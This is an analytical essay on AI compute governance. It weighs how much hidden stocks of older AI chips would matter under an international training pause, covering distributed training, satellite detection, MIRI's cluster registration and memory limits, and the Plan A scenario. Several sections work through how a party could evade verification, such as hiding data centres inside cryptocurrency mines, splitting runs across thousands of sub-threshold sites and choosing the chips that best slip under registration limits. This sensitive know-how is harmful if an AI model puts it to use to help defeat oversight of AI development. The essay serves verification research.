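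Old chips also have less memory, though pooling them partly makes up for this. Training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes about 26 terabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter. That would fill at least 640 of the smaller A100s, 320 of the larger ones or 142 B200s. Each larger A100 has the same 80 GB as an H100 but only a third of its speed, so the 317,000 needed to match the speed of 100,000 H100s would have 3.2 times as much memory in total. The same number of smaller A100s would have 1.6 times as much. But splitting a model among more chips means more communication, because the data a chip needs would often be on another chip.

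Mixing generations can waste more capacity than either problem. Suppose a party has 50,000 H100s and 50,000 A100s and gives every chip an equal share of each step. The H100s finish early and wait for the A100s, so the cluster performs like 100,000 A100s, or about 31,500 H100e. The party would do better to train on the 50,000 H100s alone.

A party that gave each H100 about three times as much text as each A100 could in principle use nearly all of the combined 66,000 H100e, although it would have to balance the work carefully. Combining chips from different manufacturers is much harder because the chips use different software, links and number formats. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) found little public evidence that anybody has trained a single model on chips from several manufacturers. A party with a mixed stock could still use the chips left out of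 the training run for experiments, inference or generating training data.

Larger clusters also stop more often. At the rate Meta reported for its newer job, the example stock of H100s would have about 29 interruptions a day, and 317,000 A100s would have about 91, or one every 16 minutes. If each interruption took up five minutes in lost work and restarting, the H100s would lose 10% of their time and the A100s 32%. The owner could reduce this loss by letting the other groups of chips continue when one group fails.

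### Huawei's systems as a test of pooling

Huawei has built products around linking weaker chips, because American export controls restrict its access to the best manufacturing. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips to work as one machine. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend has a third of a Blackwell's speed, but the Huawei system has five times as many chips, so its total speed is nearly twice as high. It also has 3.6 times the memory.

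The main drawbacks are power and wiring. The CloudMatrix draws about four times as much power as the Nvidia rack (559 kilowatts against 145), according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. That is 2.3 to 2.5 times as much power for the same computation. The CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, four of them just for switches, and needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia announced a similar system of 256 H100s in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

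The 910C is much faster than an A100. Patel and colleagues' total of 300,000 trillion operations a second implies about 0.8 H100e per chip. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses a lower total, which implies about 0.6. By either figure, the 910C, which Huawei was selling in 2025, is slower than Nvidia's H100 from 2022. 陶 (2026) writes in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* that Chinese chips may be eight to ten years behind on some measures. That seems too pessimistic for arithmetic speed.

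Developers have used Ascend clusters for serious training. Huawei claims that its Pangu model performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models trained entirely on Ascend chips, the largest with over a trillion parameters. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports a smaller job, fine-tuning all the parameters of a recent DeepSeek model on 128 Ascend 910C chips, in which all 800 training steps finished without an error.

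The closest match to a large stock of A100s is the cluster that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it used to train LongCat-2.0. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion for each token. Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese chips with less than 80 GB of memory each, and named memory as the main bottleneck. Cunningham thinks the chips were probably Ascend 910Bs, an earlier chip with 64 GB, and estimates that the run took about 10^25 FLOP. That is a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4, so nobody has yet shown that chips of this kind can complete a run of Grok 4's size.

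Meituan says the run finished without returning to an earlier saved state, though outsiders can't verify this. Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took. Cunningham assumes that the chips reached 30% utilisation while training, as Huawei's did, and that they made progress for 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. On these assumptions, 12% to 22% of the chips' theoretical capacity went into training the model. If pooled A100s did no better, 317,000 of them would take roughly 9 to 16 months to match Grok 4, rather than five.

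Cunningham's comparison of newer chips also suggests that pooling wastes a large part of a weak chip's speed. Nvidia's GB300 is about five times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT on paper, but he estimates that it is eight to ten times as fast in large training runs. His estimate comes from a model, not a measurement, and some of the gap is probably due to Nvidia's more mature software.

Huawei keeps making its systems larger. Its Atlas 950 links up to 8,192 chips and covers nearly 1,000 square metres, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026). Its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic equals that of about 4,000 H100s, so 25 such systems would match the example stock. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).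 At 384 chips each, these would total very roughly 230,000 to 300,000 H100e, spread among many owners.

All these systems were built with suitable links. Someone who collected A100s from many small dealers would have to buy or build a network for them, and that much fast optical equipment might attract attention. Patel and colleagues also argue that power does not limit Huawei's customers, because China has built so much generating capacity. That capacity helps a declared data centre, but a secret one must also hide its power use.

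### Algorithmic progress and the same old chips

The strongest objection to the obsolescence argument is that better methods keep reducing the computation a task needs, so a party hiding chips will not always need 5×10^26 FLOP.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in 2026. Western commentators have described the model as frontier-class, but Cunningham estimates that its initial training took only about 2.4×10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of the figure for Grok 4. The example stock could do that much computation in a week, and 100,000 A100s could do it in about three weeks. The estimate is rough because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham used LongCat's figure instead. The estimate also leaves out later stages of training.

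Estimates of how fast training efficiency generally improves vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about threefold a year, at which a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, gives a range of two- to sixfold. These two figures may not be independent, since both rely on research from 2024. A higher estimate is about sixfold, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

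Estimates for "catch-up" progress are higher still, at 16- to 60-fold a year. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match a model after somebody else has built it. Later developers know that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods and can train on the earlier model's answers. A secret project trying to reproduce a known dangerous capability would have the same advantages.

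The table applies these rates to the example stock over three years. The task is the one from the first worked example, which initially needs 1.25×10^28 FLOP within a year, 25 times the estimate for Grok 4. Here 2% of the chips fail each year, so 94% still work at the end. The stock's absolute weight starts at 0.10.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Computation needed after 3 years (FLOP) | Absolute weight after 3 years | Time the stock would need |
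|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25×10^28 | 0.09 | 10.6 years |
| 2-fold | 1.6×10^27 | 0.75 | 16 months |
| 3-fold | 4.6×10^26 | 2.5 | 5 months |
| 6-fold | 5.8×10^25 | 20 | 18 days |
| 16-fold | 3.1×10^24 | 390 | 23 hours |
| 50-fold | 1.0×10^23 | 12,000 | 45 minutes |
| 60-fold | 5.8×10^22 | 20,000 | 26 minutes |

The last three rows are hard to believe. Training steps must happen in sequence, so an owner could not finish a whole run in half an hour, however little arithmetic it required. Catch-up rates may also be much lower for a capability that nobody has reached yet, or once developers have made the easiest savings. But even at twofold a year, the lower end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the stock's absolute weight rises eightfold, or 7.5-fold after accounting for failures.

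### How much of this progress a secret project would get

One reply is that a hidden project would miss much of this progress. Leading developers keep many of their methods secret, and some methods, such as training with 8-bit floating-point numbers, depend on hardware that the A100 lacks. A cluster with slow links also gains less from mixture-of-experts designs.

Developing a method also takes far more computation than using it once. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of what a developer spends on a model, with most of the rest going to experiments. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more computation in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. If all the experiments also had to run on the example stock, the five months for Grok 4 would become about two years. A party might avoid much of this added time by copying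 a published design or running innocent-looking experiments on its declared chips.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, adds that small projects benefit less from better methods. An earlier estimate put the total gain at 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. For training runs of around 10^16 FLOP, the paper finds that the gain could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. Most of the 22,000-fold gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer that nearly all language models now use, and from learning to balance a model's size against the amount of text it is trained on.

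This only weakly supports the reply for the example stock, because 100,000 H100s could do runs more than ten billion times as large as one of 10^16 FLOP. The finding about the two changes matters more. A secret project already has the transformer, so it can't gain from adopting it again, and future progress could be slow if researchers don't find something equally important. They could also find it suddenly, which would give the parties to an agreement little time to respond.

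A secret project's chips can become more useful over time even if the project gets only a small part of the general progress in methods. If methods generally improve threefold a year and the project gets half of this on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.7-fold a year, its absolute weight would still grow about fivefold in three years. To make up for chip failures, the project's methods would need to improve by just over 2% a year if 2% of chips fail annually, or by about 10% if 9% do. Published papers alone would probably provide that much unless an agreement also restricted research.

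Another reply is that leading developers keep increasing the computation they use for their largest training runs, which has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If this continued for three years after Grok 4, the largest run would take about 6×10^28 FLOP, and the example stock would need 50 years to match it. Epoch AI also projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would rise from zero before February 2025 to about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

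That is a good reason to worry less about the hidden chips in a race to build the best model, but not when the difficulty of the task is fixed. An agreement that capped training would also stop the growth this argument depends on.

### How a site's age and size affect detection

Satellites detect buildings and heat, so sites that use more power are easier to find. Old chips need more power for the same work, which makes sites that use them easier to find.

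Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites would find most sites larger than 10,000 H100e, or about 10 megawatts, if nobody tries to hide them. A site of A100s would draw 10 megawatts at only about 3,900 H100e. They base this judgement largely on cooling. A site of 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which are rare on such small buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site of 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A site of 100 H100e fits into a shipping container.

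The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the results don't show whether the program can detect sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out an actively concealed site of up to 100,000 H100e. One way to hide a site that large is to put the chips somewhere that already uses a lot of electricity. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, and some use up to 500 megawatts. An electricity bill for a 140-megawatt load would not stand out among theirs. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), raises the possibility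 of sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

A party could also generate its own power and stay out of the utility's records. Epoch AI notes that xAI appears to have powered its Colossus site mainly with mobile gas turbines while training Grok 4. Such turbines would still need a fuel supply, and the chips would still give off heat.

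As algorithms improve, a given task requires a smaller site. The next table shows the power needed to train a model equal to Grok 4 in one year, assuming the computation required falls by a factor of three each year and utilisation stays at 40%.

| Years since the start | A100s (megawatts) | H100s (megawatts) | B200s (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 56 | 38 |
| 1 | 34 | 19 | 13 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
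| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A site of H100s falls below 10 megawatts after about 19 months, and a site of A100s after about 25. The A100 site's higher power use therefore gives inspectors only about six more months in which the site is large enough to find easily. If utilisation on the A100s were half as high, that period would be another seven or eight months longer.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips rather than data centres for much the same reason. It estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, which many existing data centres could supply. After two years of threefold progress, about 4,400 H100s could do the one-year Grok 4 task, and the example stock would have enough working chips for more than twenty sites of that size.

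## Training spread across many small hidden sites

A party could also divide its hidden chips among many small sites. With 16 chips in each, the example stock of 100,000 H100s would fit into 6,250 ordinary commercial buildings, none of which would stand out in a satellite image. To train a model, the chips in all these buildings would have to work together over the internet.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across many small sites from running one job across a few big data centres, as the largest technology companies might do. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run across big data centres, with 10 gigawatts of chips at about a dozen sites. Training across small sites over ordinary internet connections is a much harder engineering problem.

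### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, the groups of chips have to average their proposed changes to each of the model's parameters after every step. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips inside one server can exchange data at hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same data centre at tens of gigabytes a second. An internet connection carries hundreds of megabits a second, which is hundreds of times slower than the links between servers.

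Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over household internet connections. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange of data between sites would take about eight days. DeepSeek-V3's training took roughly 235,000 steps, so with one exchange per step, the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

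### How low-communication training works

Researchers get around this mainly by exchanging updates less often. In the best-known method, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind, every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the text for several hundred steps without contacting the others. The sites then work out how far each copy has moved and average the differences:

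Δ = (1/k) · [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

Here k is the number of sites, θ is the set of parameters they all started from, and θ₁ to θₖ are the parameters each site ended up with. A second procedure uses Δ to update the shared model, keeping some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site then receives the new shared model and starts again.

Douillard and colleagues cut communication 500-fold by having eight workers exchange updates only every 500 steps. Their model predicted text slightly better than one trained in the ordinary way with the same amount of computation. However, the models were very small, with at most 400 million parameters.

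The copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of several good copies may be worse than any of them. The problem grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI interprets later Google experiments as showing that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a run at one site for the same result.

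Developers also compress the updates. When Covenant-72B was trained over the internet, each site divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This required about 146 times less data than sending every number at 32 bits. Each site kept a record of what it had left out and added it to later updates. The sites also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than if they had sent full updates after every step.

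All of this assumes each site has enough memory for the whole model. If it doesn't, several sites can each hold some of the model's layers and pass intermediate results along, but they must then communicate during every training step. Avraham and colleagues compress these results about a hundredfold to make that communication practical.

### The largest runs so far

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest run of this kind. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using up to 20 sites at a time, each with at least eight B200s. The sites alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second and uploads to 110. The chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time. The run may not be the largest, depending on what counts, because the headline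 of Clark's *Import AI 418* (2025) had already announced a "100b distributed training run".

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Computation (FLOP) | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | 6×10^22 | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20, with at least 8 B200s each | 4.8×10^23 | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 over the whole run, mostly consumer GPUs | 2.6×10^22 | 63% as efficient as H100s in one cluster |

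The percentages for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B measure only how long the chips waited, and exclude learning lost because the copies of the model drifted apart. Covenant-72B scored about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B on several tests after training on roughly half as much text. Lidin and colleagues point out that the two models had different training data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of splitting up the run. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. Another model trained over the internet, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, scored 24% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25%.

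*Agora* (Avraham et al.) describes Pluralis-8B, a 40-day training run in which contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. Despite the number of sites, the reported speed and efficiency imply that the chips working at any one time added up to only about 40 H100e.

None of the runs in the table reached 10^24 FLOP, the lowest of the proposed ceilings on training. Covenant-72B came closest, at about half that. The example stock could do the same computation at one site in a little over three hours. Training Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much computation as Covenant-72B.

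Training over the internet has been growing quickly, however. Epoch AI estimates that the largest such runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading developers' runs. It thinks frontier-scale runs are technically feasible but doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips this decade. That doubt applies less to a government, which might already have 100,000 H100s in storage.

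### Mixed generations and reinforcement learning

Low-communication training also makes it easier to use chips of different ages, because a slow site doesn't have to hold up a fast one. In Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), groups of chips train at their own pace, and a central program merges whatever updates are ready, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text. One test used two kinds of Google TPU, with the slowest group running 18% behind the fastest even before the researchers added further delays. The chips never had to wait for each other, and the model did about as well as one trained with waiting. With models of up to 9 billion parameters, eight groups roughly matched ordinary training.

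That result seems better than Epoch AI's 1.5-fold penalty for eight sites, but the two may be compatible, because a modest loss of computation could easily be too small to detect in noisy test scores. Google also ran its experiments on its own data-centre network. An A100 has less than a third of an H100's speed, a much wider gap than 18%. The paper nevertheless suggests using the method to "scavenge older chip generations", which the owner of a mixed hidden stock would want to do.

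Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than training from scratch, because much of the work is inference. For INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to write attempts at problems and to train a 32-billion-parameter model on the results, according to Epoch AI. Writing the attempts took four times as much computation as learning from them. The machines could use a copy of the model that was a few steps out of date, so they kept working while waiting for a new one.

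This suits old chips well. At 16 bits, a model of that size takes up 64 GB, so a single 80 GB A100 can hold it. There must still be some advantage in keeping the chips together, because Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

### What MIRI's simulator predicts

MIRI's draft agreement would require owners to register any cluster with more than 16 H100e. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that this leaves a gap. The draft bans training spread across small sites, but inspectors who found a site below the limit would have trouble proving that it was part of a larger run.

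To find out how serious the gap was, Robi Rahman of MIRI's Technical Governance Team built a simulator and described it in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. It starts with the operations the chips carry out and multiplies them by an efficiency:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep

The first factor covers the loss from exchanging updates only every H steps, which is usually 2% to 10%. The loss from compression (η_comp) is about 1%. The biggest loss comes from averaging many copies of the model (η_rep), which can leave between 15% and 90% of the computation useful. The simulator applies another factor if several sites share one copy.

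It then makes a separate deduction for models that are too small. A site's memory limits the size of the model, and a small model eventually gains little from more text. The fifth column of the table shows the result, which is the computation a well-designed run at one site would need to produce an equally good model. The sites have 100-megabit-per-second connections and can take up to two years to finish training. The GH200 is a version of the H100 with up to 144 GB of memory.

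| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Chips per site | Efficiency η | Equivalent run at one site (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 16 H100s | 80% | 1.3×10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 16 GH200s | 37% | 6.4×10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8×10^25 | 625 | 50 A100s | 15% | 1.2×10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 16 H100s | 39% | 2.1×10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The row with two sites is the most believable, because developers have already trained models across more sites than that. In that row, 32 H100s, a tiny fraction of the example stock, could exceed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in two years.

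The larger runs look far less attractive. The run in the third row, which is meant to match the computation used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, uses 31,250 A100s for two years. At one site and 40% utilisation, the same chips could train an equally good model in about five weeks. The run in the last row uses 75,000 H100s for two years, but they could do the same work in about eight days at one site. In that run, each copy of the model is split between two sites, and Rahman's figures imply that the chips would be idle more than 90% of the time while data travels between the sites.

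These comparisons may exaggerate the loss. Rahman chose the cheapest way to reach each target amount of raw computation, so a party that cared more about model quality could probably find a better arrangement. A small model trained for a long time is also cheaper to run afterwards.

The predictions become very uncertain with hundreds of sites. Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with up to 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B supports his assumptions about compression and waiting, but it used only about 20 copies. Better methods could also reduce the efficiency loss. *SPICE* (2026) reports that exchanging fewer numbers with more partners limits the decline in quality as the number of copies grows.

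Rahman allows two years for a training run because a strict agreement would slow progress. Today a run that long would be a mistake, since a rival who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. His formula puts the longest sensible run at about four and a half months at current rates of progress, but at two years if an agreement slows hardware, software and investment enough. A party with hidden chips gets no new hardware anyway. If its methods alone improved, by threefold a year, its longest sensible run would be about 11 months by the same formula.

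A party willing to hide larger sites would lose much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers dividing 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres and argues that a government could easily afford 30% higher costs. Under Epoch AI's rule, training across 20 sites would take about 80% longer, so a run the size of Grok 4's would take nine months instead of five. But each site would have 5,000 H100s and draw several megawatts, making it easier to find than one with 16.

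### Why a memory limit bears hardest on old chips

MIRI responded to the simulator's results by adding a memory limit to its definition. An owner would have to register a cluster if it had more than 16 H100e of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

The larger A100 shows why the original limit was too loose. It matches an H100's 80 GB of memory at 0.315 times the speed, so a site could have 50 of them and stay under the limit:

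50 × 0.315 ≈ 15.8 H100e and 50 × 80 GB = 4,000 GB

That is more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. The extra memory lets a site train a larger model, which reduces both of the main losses in the simulator. The A100 is also cheap, at about $7,000 in Rahman's estimates. He finds that it is often the best chip for evading the original rule, which is the opposite of what the obsolescence argument would imply.

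The memory limit allows only 16 of these A100s, since 16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB. Together they provide 5 H100e, less than a third of what the site had before. The next table shows the same calculation for other chips, mostly using Rahman's figures for speed and memory.

| Chip | Allowed by the computing limit | Their memory (GB) | Allowed by both limits | Capacity under both limits (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
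| A100, 80 GB | 50 | 4,000 | 16 | 5.0 |
| A100, 40 GB | 50 | 2,000 | 32 | 10.1 |
| Ascend 910B | 49 | 3,136 | 20 | 6.5 |
| Ascend 910C | 26 | 3,328 | 10 | 6.1 |
| GH200 | 16 | 2,304 | 8 | 8 |
| H100 | 16 | 1,280 | 16 | 16 |
| B200 | 6 | 1,080 | 6 | 15 |

The important factor is a chip's memory relative to its speed. That ratio is high in the A100 because Nvidia has since increased speed faster than memory, but it is also high in Huawei's more recent 910C. The GH200 loses half its capacity even though it belongs to the same generation as the H100.

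For 100,000 of the larger A100s, the memory limit would raise the minimum number of small sites from 2,000 to 6,250. At 16 bytes per parameter, it would also cut the largest model each site could hold for training from about 250 billion parameters (on 50 chips) to 80 billion (on 16). Rahman estimates that an evader would need about five times as many sites to get an equally good model, and that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. In its April summary, MIRI said the cost would nearly double. Rahman's figure is later and more specific, so it is probably the better guide, though neither matters much for a party that bought its chips years ago.

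The memory limit does nothing about the example stock, because 16 H100s are exactly at both limits. That is a significant gap if cheating parties hide their newest chips. The limit is still worth having, since it would affect few ordinary users; a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB. If inspectors found 17 of the larger A100s at an unregistered site, they could establish a violation without proving what the chips were doing.

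### Staff, repairs and network traffic

Each small site is hard to detect, but running many of them takes a lot of people. Somebody has to rent each building, install the servers and repair them. MIRI expects a large network to require tens of thousands of sites with technicians visiting each one, any of whom could report it. The example stock would need 6,250 sites if each held the full 16 H100s. Even if one technician could look after 20 sites, the network would need more than 300 technicians.

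Failures make this worse. Suppose that 2% of chips die each year and that the model fills a site's memory, so that losing one chip stops the site. The chance that a site of 16 chips loses at least one in a year is

1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 28%.

About 1,700 sites in the example stock would then stop each year, or nearly five a day. Matching the stock's capacity with A100s under the memory limit would take almost 20,000 sites, and about 15 would stop each day. If 9% of the chips failed each year, 78% of sites would lose at least one chip a year.

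At a single large site, a small resident team could make these repairs with parts from other broken machines, but with thousands of sites, technicians would have to carry the parts between buildings. The owner could avoid many visits by training a smaller model that still fits on a site's remaining chips after a few fail, or by abandoning broken sites, but both would waste already scarce capacity.

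Purchases are a weaker clue to training on hidden chips. Rahman argues that investigators could notice a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware. But hidden chips would already have been bought, so investigators would have to look for later spending on servers, power equipment and leases, which is much less distinctive.

Network traffic can reveal training if inspectors have access to the machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compared workloads on four A100s in two servers. Ordinary training sent at least 2 gigabytes a second between the servers, while running a model sent about 10 kilobytes. With DiLoCo, total traffic fell about a hundredfold, but each exchange still produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, above the alarm level of 1 megabyte. The test was very small and left out reinforcement learning.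 The monitoring software ran on the owner's machines, so the owner could have falsified the readings.

Such monitoring could make it harder for a party to add declared chips to a hidden run, but it can't find a site where nobody has installed it. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious transfers, but concedes that a competent adversary might defeat this method. Rahman rates its effectiveness as very low. *The Closing Window* also considers lowering the registration limit further, which would make inspections more intrusive for everyone else.

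MIRI's April summary concludes that an evader would be "highly unlikely" to keep such an operation secret, which seems too confident when the evader is a government. Rahman's full assessment rates whistleblower rewards as highly effective against private groups but not against states, whose employees are hard for a foreign programme to reach or protect. It rates chip registries, the memory limit and short-notice inspections as only moderately effective against states, and argues for combining them. One discovered site might lead inspectors to others, though a training run that tolerates failures could continue without that site.

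Rahman also considers having chips prove their location by exchanging timed signals with known servers. If manufacturers built this into most new chips, a large group that stopped responding would be a warning. But many existing chips lack the firmware for this and can't be upgraded, so this gap in monitoring will last as long as they keep working.

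## Three proposed agreements and what each does to the weight of hidden chips

The rate at which hidden chips lose relative weight depends mostly on the growth of declared capacity, which the parties to an agreement can control. Some proposals would let the world's computing capacity keep growing under supervision. Others would stop AI development and might also cap chip production. The example stock of 100,000 H100s could become trivial within five years under one agreement and keep nearly all its weight under another.

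### Plan A: declared capacity keeps growing

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of mental work. Its six authors intend it mainly as a recommendation. They want to delay superintelligence until 2040 and meanwhile let dozens of companies in several countries advance together. The companies would share "everything but the model weights", as co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put it in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*.

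In the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says the two governments would take joint control of new chip production and trace existing chips through customer records. They would then move almost all of the existing chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Both countries would raise a ceiling on what AI may do, at the same pace. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

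In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of a world total of about 200 million. The project has five times the capacity of the example stock, but its share is half the example stock's share of today's total. A world total of 200 million is ten times the total at the end of 2025, which implies growth of about 2.15-fold a year, somewhat slower than the latest rate of 2.6-fold.

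The authors' own estimate of how much China could hide has a wider range. They give an 80% chance that a well-run Chinese effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's capacity without leaving unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the deal and faced competent American efforts to stop it. With 200 million H100e in the world, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million.

Astral Codex Ten puts the hidden share at 1.5%, just above the top of that range, and concludes that the United States could be sure of at least 98.5% of China's chips. This doesn't follow if the 1.5% is a share of the world's capacity. China had about 5.5% of that capacity at the end of 2025, or about 9% if Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling is right. If its share is similar in 2029, hiding 1.5% of the world's capacity would mean hiding between a sixth and a quarter of its own, which would matter to a rival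 trying to match China's declared capacity.

According to Astral Codex Ten, even a secret project with 1.5% of the 200 million H100e would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, mainly because AI research needs a lot of computation. About half of the 200 million would be doing research and development. Those 100 million could do as much computation in less than four months as the secret project's 3 million could do in ten years.

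Over ten years, chip failures would matter a little. If 2% of the hidden chips failed each year, the project would lose about 9% of the computation it could otherwise have done over the decade. With a 9% annual failure rate, it would lose about 35%, but even that loss would not make a dangerous project harmless.

A bigger uncertainty is how much the project could learn from everybody else. Plan A would make AI research public, so a secret project could read about each new method as soon as its rivals did. To limit this, Plan A would hold back progress in algorithms and let declared companies improve their models mainly by using more chips. This is a sensible way to use the difference between the two kinds of weight, because a secret project can't copy a data centre the way it can copy a published method. If methods improved by 20% and 2% of the hidden chips failed each year, the project's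 absolute weight would grow 2.2-fold in five years, compared with 220-fold if methods improved threefold a year.

One reader of the scenario asked what would stop the secret project from rediscovering the forbidden methods itself. A shortage of chips wouldn't stop it completely. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100e could repeat the Grok 4 training run about once a month, or run many smaller experiments. The project would be far slower than an unrestricted industry, but the declared companies would have agreed to go slowly too.

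The authors are very confident that no secret project would remain by 2040, because they expect better tools by then, including reliable lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without revealing its secrets. Even without these tools, they think inspectors would very probably find a project of this size, though they are less sure of that. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* calls some of the plan's protections against cheating "pretty far-out" and compares its politics to a fairy tale. The political criticism applies to any treaty of this kind, but the criticism of the protections is more specific to this plan, since nobody can yet build the lie detectors. Larsen (2026) acknowledged a great deal of uncertainty about the best strategies in *Plan A*, a post suggesting further research, published the day after the release. The team had also disagreed about secret projects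 while writing the scenario.

Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, has a different objection. He says Plan A adds "dry tinder", meaning a growing mass of chips that the rules keep away from dangerous research but that their owners could quickly redirect if the rules collapsed. A government that seized 1% of the 200 million declared H100e would have 2 million, four times as many as the secret project, and they would probably be newer. So growth in the declared stock makes hidden chips less important, but it also increases the damage that declared chips could do if the agreement failed. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a real risk, noting that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

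Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips if the other broke the deal. This might deter a government from seizing its declared data centres, because the other side would know where they were. But it would also give governments a reason to hide chips. If both sides carried out the threat, hidden chips' share of the total could jump from a fraction of a percent to nearly all of it.

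### Replacing old chips with ones that can prove what they do

An agreement could also change what declared chips can do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting each AI chip with a second, trusted processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. They call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The second processor could confirm to outsiders what the chip had been used for and block forbidden uses.

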